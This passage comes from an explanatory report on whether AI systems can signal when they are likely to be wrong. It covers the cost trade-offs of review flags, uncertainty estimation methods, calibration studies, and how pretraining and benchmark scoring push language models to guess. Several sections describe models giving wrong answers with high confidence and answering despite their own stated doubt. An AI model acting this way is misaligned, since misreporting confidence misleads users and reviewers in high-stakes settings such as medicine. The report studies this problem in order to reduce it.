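The width of this range depends on how well the flags separate wrong answers from correct ones. If the system flagged 150 cases at random, about 5% of both the flagged and unflagged cases would be wrong. Both limits would then be 40, so the flags would be worthless at any stakes.

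Within the range, the flags save most at C = 40, where they cost 1,300 less than either checking everything or checking nothing. At C = 100 they save 700 compared with checking everything, and at C = 170 nothing. Richardson shows that a forecast is always worth most when the ratio of protection cost to loss equals the frequency of the event. At C = 40 that ratio is 2/40, or 5%, which is the system's error rate. Checking everything and checking nothing then cost the same, so extra information helps most.

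Real forecasts show a similar pattern. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They were useless to people whose ratio was below 0.2 or above 0.6. At about 0.3, they provided up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of people, because each person could choose a threshold to suit their own costs.

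An AI system that reports a score for each case, rather than a fixed flag, gives its user the same freedom. If a cautious user of the system above lowers the threshold until it flags 400 cases, containing 49 of the 50 errors, the total cost is 800 + C. At C = 1,000 the total is 1,800, slightly less than the cost of checking everything and far less than the 10,300 that the original flags would cost. The lower threshold remains better than checking everything until C reaches 1,200. It requires 250 more checks than the original flags to find nine more errors, which is broadly consistent with Chow's result.

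An imperfect signal is therefore worth most at moderate to high stakes. Even there, its calculated value depends on reviewers checking every flagged case and not treating the absence of a flag as proof that an output is right.

### When the stakes are extreme

At C = 10,000, the ten unflagged errors account for 100,000 of the total cost of 100,300. Reducing the number of false alarms would make almost no difference. If the system still flags 150 cases but misses m errors, following its flags is cheaper than checking everything only when

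300 + mC < 2,000, or m < 1,700/C.

At C = 10,000, the acceptable limit would be 0.17 missed errors per 1,000 cases, or about one in every 300 errors the system makes, but the system in the example misses one in five.

Even if engineers built a signal that good, they would have trouble proving it. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, explains that finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that the risk is zero. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one case in 1,000 is wrong, testers need about 2,995 independent cases without an error. The signal described above would have to leave fewer than one error in every 5,000 unflagged cases, and showing that would take about 15,000 clean ones. It would take more if the cases resembled one another, like invoices from the same supplier, and a distribution shift could invalidate the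 result. At more ordinary stakes, testers need fewer cases. In one of Lijo's examples, where an error in a draft takes ten hours to fix, 352 clean drafts in a row justify no longer checking.

This seems to count against the view that silence about uncertainty is a core safety problem. People who hold that view care most about severe harm, yet when C is very large, the best policy in the example is to check every output, flagged or not. The objection is correct for an organisation that can check everything reliably. A small clinic with a few dozen scans a week and a specialist free to read them should have the specialist read them all.

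Many organisations can't check every case, because some systems act too fast for anyone to check and others produce far more than reviewers can read. Suppose reviewers have time for only 150 of the 1,000 cases. If they choose at random, they will find 7.5 errors on average and miss 42.5. If they choose the flagged cases, they will miss 10. The signal then prevents harm worth 32.5C, which keeps growing with the stakes. Lonkar includes a limit on reviewers' time when setting the threshold. If no threshold meets both that limit and the limits on errors, the system can't be used without full review, and its owners must not relax the threshold after seeing the test results.

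Reviewers also make mistakes. Lonkar derives a condition for when review is worthwhile despite them. In the units of the example, it is worth checking a case when

p < 1 − r − 2/C,

where p is the chance that the system is right and r is the chance that the case is still wrong after review. As C grows, 2/C shrinks towards zero, and review is worthwhile only where the system is more likely to be wrong than the reviewed result. If r is 2%, checking the unflagged cases does harm at any stakes, because only 1.2% of them were wrong to begin with. Checking everything would leave 20 errors, while checking only the flagged cases would leave 13.

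That result depends on reviewers sometimes changing right answers to wrong ones. If they never do this but miss a fifth of the errors they see, checking everything leaves 10 errors and checking only the flagged cases leaves 18, so full review is still better at extreme stakes. Anyone choosing between the two policies needs to know which kind of mistake their reviewers make. Lonkar recommends measuring both kinds but provides no measurements.

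Full review can also cost so much that the system is no longer worth using. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that an AI tool pays for itself even under full review if checking an output is much cheaper than producing it, as when the tool copies fields out of documents. In work that depends on judgement, checking may cost nearly as much as making the decision, in which case the tool no longer pays for itself.

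Reviewers can also combine the two policies by checking every flagged case and applying their ordinary review to the rest. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flags only 60% of the errors it can detect, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reach it with combined review. Ordinary review matters because there are types of error the AI cannot detect, even if it flags every error it can.

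*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) offers some evidence that imperfect AI judgements can become more useful as requirements tighten. It tests a method that combines AI scores with human checks on selected items. As the permitted error rate fell from 5% to 0.01%, the method's savings over purely human checking rose from about 35% to 39%. However, the method uses many items to answer one statistical question, and under the strictest target it drew on 835 items instead of 269. A larger pool can make up for mistakes on individual items, but it doesn't help a patient whose scan the system misread.

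The remaining choice is not to deploy the system. Suppose its work on 1,000 cases is worth 20,000 and reviewers can check 150 of them. The system is worth using only while C is below about 460 if reviewers choose cases at random, but until C reaches 1,970 if they use the system's flags to choose. A good signal therefore makes some dangerous uses acceptable, but above 1,970 the system does more harm than good even with its warnings.

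For irreversible harm, even that limit may be too high. Richardson notes that such calculations assume people can put a number on every consequence and care only about their average costs in the long run. An organisation that a single failure would destroy cannot rely on a long-run average, so it has reason to stop well before C reaches 1,970.

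## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

The flags in the 1,000-case example caught 40 of the 50 errors and raised 110 false alarms, which gives an AUROC of 0.84 for a yes-or-no flag. That signal was hypothetical. Whether real ones do as well depends on how engineers estimate uncertainty and how closely the cases in deployment resemble the test cases.

### How researchers estimate uncertainty

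A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescale them to add up to one. If they are 0.45, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.03, the model's confidence in A is 0.45/0.60, or 75%. This takes little extra computation, since the model already computes the probabilities to produce its answer.

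Token probabilities are a less reliable measure of confidence for free text. Rudner and Toner point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are all correct answers to the same question. The model divides its probability among them, so a low probability for one wording doesn't necessarily mean low confidence in the fact. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) observed a different problem with reasoning aloud in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the probability of the token "C" is inflated, regardless of any doubts expressed earlier.

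The simplest alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Anyone can do this with any chatbot, but the numbers are coarse. The six non-reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested gave a multiple of 5% about 91% of the time. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which more than 75% of responses on a 0–100 scale fell on just three values. A threshold cannot separate two answers with the same score, so this clustering limits how well the scores can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Timing also matters, as *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found by comparing the confidence models stated before and after solving a problem. In mathematics, the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.500, no better than guessing, to 0.791. For factual recall the gains were modest.

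A third approach is to check whether repeated answers agree, as in the earlier bridge example. Semantic entropy is a version of this that first groups the answers by meaning, so that "1932" and "it opened in 1932" count as the same answer. In the simplest form, if p_k is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is

−Σ p_k ln p_k.

If six of ten answers date the bridge to 1932, three to 1934 and one to 1930, the entropy is about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 estimation methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming. Two methods that score how similar the sampled answers are did best overall, although the results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. The drawback is that ten answers take roughly ten times as much computing as one.

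Ensembles apply the same idea to separately trained models. If five retinal classifiers all put the chance of disease between 28% and 32%, uncertainty is low, but if their estimates range from 5% to 80%, it is high. Such models tend to agree on inputs that resemble their training data and may disagree on others.

Bayesian methods replace each fixed parameter in a network with a range of plausible values, each with its own probability, and measure how much the predictions vary across them. According to Rudner and Toner, an exact calculation would represent the model's uncertainty accurately, but nobody can carry one out for a modern neural network. Engineers have to use approximations such as Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run. These approximations are often useful, but they aren't guaranteed to represent the model's uncertainty accurately.

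Conformal prediction can guarantee how often a model's ranges will contain the right answer, provided new cases come from the same process as past ones. Suppose a forecaster wants a range that has a 95% chance of containing tomorrow's maximum temperature. She takes 99 past days that the model did not train on, works out how far off each forecast was, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the 95th error is 3ºF, she reports each new forecast as plus or minus 3ºF, so a forecast of 85ºF becomes 82ºF to 88ºF. If tomorrow comes from the same process as the past days, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the 95th is 95%. This holds even for a bad model, but its ranges will be wider. For a question with fixed options, the method produces a set of options instead of a range, and a larger set means more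 doubt.

The guarantee is an average over all days, so the range might hold on nearly every calm day and fail on a third of the stormy ones. It also holds only if there is no distribution shift. If the 99 past days were all in summer, it doesn't apply to January. Rudner and Toner observe that the usual assumptions would fail in all the applications where models tend to go wrong and a warning would be most useful, and that users often cannot detect the failure.

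### How well the estimates separate right answers from wrong ones

Yona and colleagues collected AUROC figures from studies of factual questions and found that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4's best score on medical questions was also 0.79, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, which contain many obscure facts.

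Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with confidence scores that had an AUROC of 0.71. They adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so that any remaining problem came from the scores' poor ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The simulated system abstains whenever its confidence is below a threshold. Raising that threshold until wrong answers fall from 25% of all questions to 5% also discards 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is about 28%. It drops below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above, which they say is far beyond any method reported for questions that depend heavily on knowledge.

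Out of 1,000 questions, the system would get 750 right and 250 wrong if it answered them all.

| AUROC | Right answers discarded | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 390 | 360 | 50 | 12% |
| 0.85 | 210 | 540 | 50 | 8% |
| 0.95 | fewer than 38 | more than 712 | 50 | under 7% |

The loss is large because right and wrong answers overlap in confidence. An AUROC of 0.71 means that in 29 of every 100 random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer has the higher confidence. A threshold high enough to remove 200 of the 250 wrong answers also removes about half of the right ones. Removing more errors discards even more right answers, since the remaining errors have the highest confidence. With the same confidence distributions, reducing the error rate among the answers given from 12% to 5% would mean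 discarding about 97% of the right ones.

Instead of discarding the 590 withheld answers, a clinic could send them to a reviewer. The reviewer would find 200 errors, compared with about 148 in 590 answers chosen at random, a modest gain for so much checking.

Recalibration does little to reduce the overlap. In one experiment from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 got 53% of 554 placements right in a collaborative task with images, while its confidence, taken from token probabilities, averaged 97%. Rescaling the probabilities by a single constant lowered the average to 53%, which removed the overconfidence, but the AUROC went from 0.64 to 0.62. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave an AUROC of 0.65.

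Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may not be able to get much better at separating truths from errors, because the information needed to do so is often missing from their internal state. They note that probes, small classifiers used to detect falsehood from a model's internal activity, generalise poorly. Researchers have also trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but the effect did not carry over to hallucinations. The opposing view is that models do represent the truth internally and researchers just need better tools to extract it.

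*When Words Fall Short* (2026) gives this opposing view some support. Its trained estimator, which combines a model's written reasoning with features of its internal state, scored an AUROC of 0.878 on mathematics problems. The stated confidence of GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored between 0.58 and 0.69. But the estimator had trained on problems from one of the three collections in the test. Errors may also be easier to detect in mathematics than in recalling an obscure date, since a faulty derivation can leave traces in the working.

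Developers still have to balance unanswered questions against wrong answers. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

### Hard questions, easy questions and questions with no right answer

In a study with preregistered main analyses, Michael and colleagues asked 11 models how confident they were in their answers to six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic puzzles from law school admission tests, but underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

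Sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, so the LifeEval test varies difficulty alone. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. In the hardest version, where the guess must be within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the actual figure was 9.6%. In the easiest, where it must be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual figure was 92.0%.

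The systems' confidence fell as tasks got harder, but not by enough, which is also true of people. A calibration record from one job is therefore hard to apply to another. If a hospital finds its system underconfident on routine cases and raises all of its confidence scores to correct for this, it will make the system's overconfidence on difficult cases worse.

The five reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, did much better on LifeEval. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But LifeEval is easy in one respect, because the difficulty is visible in the question, whereas a question about an obscure battle doesn't show whether the model has its date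 right.

In a harder test, *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct option in 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Five models chose this option on only 15.6% to 38.2% of questions. GPT-5, the most accurate on the original questions, chose it on 19.2%. Its mean confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69, but the share of questions it got wrong with high confidence (above roughly 0.8) rose from 3.4% to 18.6%. For the small open model Llama 3 8B, that share reached 82.8%.

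The low abstention rates are less bad than they look, because the questions weren't missing any information. A model that worked out the right answer but didn't find it on the list had some reason to reject "insufficient information" as false. "None of these" would have been a fairer option. GPT-5's confidence was also somewhat informative. About 77% of its wrong answers fell below the high-confidence threshold, so a reviewer who checked every answer below it would have seen most of them. Still, a 12-point drop is small when every medical option is wrong.

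The same researchers added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence barely changed, which they interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the questions were otherwise the same, and accuracy barely changed either. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, so lowering its confidence would have made its calibration worse.

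Giving a model an explicit option to abstain seems to help. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to measure uncertainty on medical multiple-choice questions. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Adding an option to abstain raised the measured uncertainty and made abstention safer, far more than altering the questions did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement.

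### Results on newer models

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on research mathematics. In August 2026, the model listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. It then tried to settle them. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because they had already been solved or were badly worded. On the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

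The model's ranking of the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714, was much better than its probability estimates. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the highest-ranked conjectures, but should expect most of those attempts to fail. The AUROC is imprecise because it is based on nine successes, five of which came from two groups of closely linked problems. The model also made its predictions before starting work, and the results in *Beyond Calibration* suggest that this is harder than judging a finished answer.

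*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a higher figure. In a pilot with 108 scored trials per model, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919, though that score depends on about six errors. Discrimination did not rise steadily with capability, since the older and smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.873 and GPT-5-nano only 0.644. GPT-5.5 made too few errors for its AUROC to be estimated. This problem will grow for testers, who need a good number of errors to find out whether a signal detects them.

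Two other studies deliberately made the tasks difficult. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models questions about a folder of financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with those files buried among others. Accuracy fell for every model, in the worst case from 85.2% to 67.5%. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, but warns that several of the paper's conclusions depend on how an automatic grader scored the answers.

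*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge the age of a text's author and included an item in which the writing style pointed to the wrong person. For five of the six, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher on wrong answers. For three of them, a rule that sent low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have tended to send the right answers and let the wrong ones through. The task is narrow and artificial, but it shows that a confidence signal can reverse when a familiar cue becomes misleading.

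### Errors made with full confidence

The most serious objection, which Varshney and Alemzadeh raised in 2016, is that confidence can mislead on inputs unlike the training data. On such inputs, a model may keep repeating the same wrong answer, which makes its semantic entropy zero. The members of an ensemble may share a mistake, and conformal prediction loses its guarantee. Engineers can train a model to be uncertain about unfamiliar data by showing it examples, but the examples cover only the kinds of unfamiliar data that someone anticipated. In an example from Rudner and Toner, a retinal classifier that has learned to be uncertain about common image faults may still fail on scans from another hospital's equipment.

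They call such surprises unknown unknowns. The survey by Liu and colleagues supports the worry, reporting that models are particularly poor at predicting a task's difficulty when the task is hard or unlike their training data. It also cites research that found high-certainty hallucinations across many models and tasks. These can occur even with ordinary questions, because a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it consistently.

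In testing, a signal might flag 60% of the errors that doctors would miss, but on a new kind of scan it might flag only 10%. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, it would then stop 15 errors instead of 90. The hospital may not learn of the drop until patients have been harmed.

The evidence suggests that partial signals still help with familiar kinds of input, where an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 is well above chance. But none of these tests weights errors by their consequences, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from the errors that the signal misses. If confident mistakes on unusual patients are also the most damaging, a signal could catch 80% of errors and prevent much less than 80% of the harm.

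Another reply is to widen models' knowledge, which Yona and colleagues propose as a remedy for honest mistakes. This works for gaps developers can find, but they can't deliberately fill the ones they haven't foreseen. More knowledge also doesn't necessarily improve a model's uncertainty signal. Yona and colleagues argue that most gains in factual accuracy have come from storing more facts, with less progress in separating what a model knows from what it doesn't. Ou and colleagues found that larger models have lower uncertainty estimates. That is appropriate if those models are right more often, but it could also make their remaining errors harder to spot.

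Rudner and Toner warn about false confidence. To guard against it, a hospital could have specialists read every doubtful scan and a random tenth of the confident ones. In the 1,000-case example, where ten of the 850 unflagged cases were wrong, specialists would make 85 extra checks and find one more error on average. Over several months, these checks would show whether the signal still worked, and they could reveal a distribution shift after it had begun. They would do little for patients whose scans arrived early in the shift, and a doctor still would not know how far to trust a high score on a kind of scan that nobody had checked.

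## Why systems state more confidence than they have

A language model's internal uncertainty signal helps a doctor only if it shows in the model's answer, and often it doesn't. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which leading models usually sounded sure of their answers even when they were likely to give a contradictory answer if asked again. The explanations mostly concern training. Models first learn to produce likely text, and developers then choose between versions using tests that give no credit for answering "I don't know."

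### How learning from text leads to guessing

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this pushes the model towards making false statements, even if every text in the collection is true.

The proof links writing true statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Take a set of plausible statements, V of them valid and E of them false. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are false ones drawn at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as "accepted" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as "rejected" otherwise. If J is the share of test items that this procedure misjudges, the share of false statements in the model's own writing is at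 least

2J − V/E − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from its training text. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text.

Suppose, for example, that the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, so the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the procedure rejects them all. This is correct for the false dates and wrong for the true one, so J is one half. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

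The model could avoid the error by writing "I don't know". But if it wrote this more often than it appears in the training text, δ would grow, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions of the text. They call a small δ a weak form of calibration, and conclude that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense. This kind of calibration concerns how closely the model imitates a body of text, and a model can depart from the text while its stated confidence still matches its accuracy perfectly.

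A further theorem predicts how many errors to expect on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that follow no pattern. If s is the share of N training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and each question has E possible wrong answers, then with at least 99% probability the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This minimum is lower for smaller training sets. With δ at zero, the formula gives 18% for 100 million examples, but only about 8% for one million.

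The number of facts a model has seen only once indicates how many it has never seen. The model could have memorised the facts it saw once, so the errors come mainly from the unseen ones. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation will be new by the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in a collection of text appear only once, then roughly a fifth of further questions drawn in the same way will be about people whose birthdays are missing from it, and the model can only guess those birthdays.

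The theorem fits the fact that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear in the data many times. But models are notorious for inventing book and article references, even though these also tend to appear repeatedly, on authors' websites and in other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The share of facts that appear only once in the data therefore sets a minimum error rate under idealised conditions, and real error rates can be much higher.

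### Why scoring rewards a guess

These theorems describe a model straight after pretraining, so they don't explain why it still guesses after developers have put a great deal of effort into correcting it. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Under this scoring, guessing is the better strategy whenever an answer has any chance of being right.

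Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left almost nothing unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but only about one in five of the answers it gave were right, compared with more than two in five for GPT-5-mini.

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that test's grading instructions could rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing factual errors. They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

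This account better explains why models answer when they should abstain than why they sound sure. A grader who only checks the date would usually give "probably 1932" the same mark as "1932", so hedging would not usually lower the model's score. Yona and colleagues offer other explanations for the tone. Much of the internet text used in pretraining sounds authoritative, so it contains few examples of doubt for models to imitate. Later training also tends to concentrate a model's probability on its most likely answer, which distorts probabilities that were fairly well calibrated before. And people may prefer decisive answers, in which case training on human ratings will reward decisiveness.

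However, later training can apparently distort one expression of uncertainty and leave another usable. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which models trained on human feedback often stated confidence figures that were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

### What happens when a test states the penalty

If scoring causes the problem, different scoring should help. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which each question states how wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. This gives the model the information it needs to apply the confidence threshold L/(1 + L), and to guess freely when wrong answers carry no penalty.

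Researchers used SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to test which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains.

On ordinary questions, the remedy greatly reduced wrong answers and reduced right answers by less. The table gives approximate percentages for these questions, derived from the published scores. The last three columns show the average score per question when a wrong answer loses one point.

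| | Right / wrong, no remedy | Right / wrong, with remedy | Score, penalty unstated | Score, penalty stated | Score, penalty stated, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 | 61 / 9 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 | 42 / 14 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 | 36 / 15 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 | 34 / 20 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The remedy removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the four models, but a developer who ranked these models by accuracy would reject it every time. When the question stated the rules, the remedy improved every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. (At a penalty of 0, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.) Stating a penalty of one point raised all four scores even without the remedy.

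The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

Instructions can also make a cautious model answer more often. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only right answers would count, its abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and it overtook o4-mini on accuracy. A developer could therefore train a model to abstain in normal use and still compete on tests that reward guessing, provided the tests state their scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state such rules. Someone asking a chatbot about a drug interaction, for example, is unlikely to specify a penalty for a wrong answer.

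### Models that ignore their own stated doubt

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test, RiskEval, and got a worse result. They tested ten models from 2025 on questions of varying difficulty, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked the models how confident they were. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost everything, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made hardly any difference.

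The models' stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either. An honest forecaster's confidence wouldn't change, because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right, but Wang and colleagues count the models' unchanged confidence as a lack of sensitivity to the penalty. The models' actual failure is that they don't use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer, as when a model reports 70% confidence and still answers when the penalty for a wrong answer is 100.

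The researchers then made that decision for the models by recording an abstention wherever the stated confidence fell below the threshold for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this raised the models' scores by 0.31 to 0.69 at penalties of 10 or more, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

Wang and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the confidence figures contain useful information. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because every score was still negative, and abstaining on every question would have scored zero. Much of the improvement may have come from answering fewer questions. GPT-5-nano, whose stated confidence averaged 51%, scored almost exactly zero, while Qwen3-Next-Think, which averaged 94%, scored −0.37 because many of its wrong answers still cleared the threshold. The same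 procedure also raised scores on easier questions, which better supports their view.

The two studies conflict on whether models respond to a stated penalty at all, possibly for several reasons. Kalai and colleagues tested the largest models of four companies, while Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller and cheaper ones. SimpleQA tests knowledge of obscure facts, whereas Humanity's Last Exam often requires long reasoning, and models may be less likely to abstain after reasoning their way to an answer. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which extended reasoning increased hallucination or made abstention worse. The wording also differed, since Kalai and colleagues offered a reward for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors, but they got similar results in a small check with penalties.

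Both studies found that models answered far too often when errors had serious consequences, so neither supports letting the model decide whether to answer in a high-stakes setting. A hospital would do better to correct the model's confidence against a record of past cases, then have a separate program compare it with a threshold. All 14 models tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

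### How often current models abstain

More recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without tools. They gain a point for each right answer, lose one for each wrong answer and get zero for abstaining. The net score ranges from −100 to 100.

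The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", whose name is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page of the testing company behind the benchmark, defines it as

wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, counting only the questions it fails to get right. Because the formula leaves out right answers, the rate doesn't measure what share of the model's answers are wrong.

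Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 illustrates the difference. It has the highest accuracy on the current version, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Those figures imply that it gets about 12% of questions wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Wrong answers are therefore roughly 57% of the questions it fails to get right, which is its hallucination rate, although only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, is third at 8%, so a low rate doesn't require exceptional knowledge.

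Which model is safer depends on the stakes. An imaginary cautious model that gets 40% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4% would get 2.4% wrong. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the cautious model about 38. With a penalty of nine, Fable 5.2 scores −29 and the cautious model 18. The cautious model scores higher once the penalty exceeds about four points, so a ranking by net score suits fairly low stakes.

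Results from September 2026, on an older and easier set of questions, show that companies can move along this trade-off or improve on it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points as a share of all questions, so the net score stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better, with a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and accuracy 4 points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

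OpenAI's figures for the same two models are very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI first listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in its launch announcement, then changed it to 2% within hours. It also lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance. Rates of 2% and 51% can hardly measure the same thing, so a buyer who sees "hallucination rate" in an announcement needs to know which questions the company used and what the rate is a percentage of.

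The incentives may be shifting a little. When Kalai and colleagues surveyed leaderboards in 2025, they found almost no tests that penalised errors. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows that one such test, AA-Omniscience, is now among the nine in the company's overall ranking of models. A developer that wants to rank high there has some reason to teach its models to abstain when unsure.

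### Training models to report doubt

A developer can also change what training rewards. One method is to ask the model for a confidence figure with each answer and include that figure in its score. Damani and others proposed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (c − y)².

The second term is the Brier score, a "proper scoring rule", which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If the reward counts only right answers, its expected reward is 0.6 whatever confidence it states. With the Brier term included, its expected reward is 0.20 if it states 100%, 0.27 if it states 90%, and 0.36 if it states 60%.

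The first term is also needed because, without it, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about calibration error, which would be zero for a model that always gave wrong answers with 0% confidence. With both terms, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right earns p² points on average, so it still gains by finding the most likely answer.

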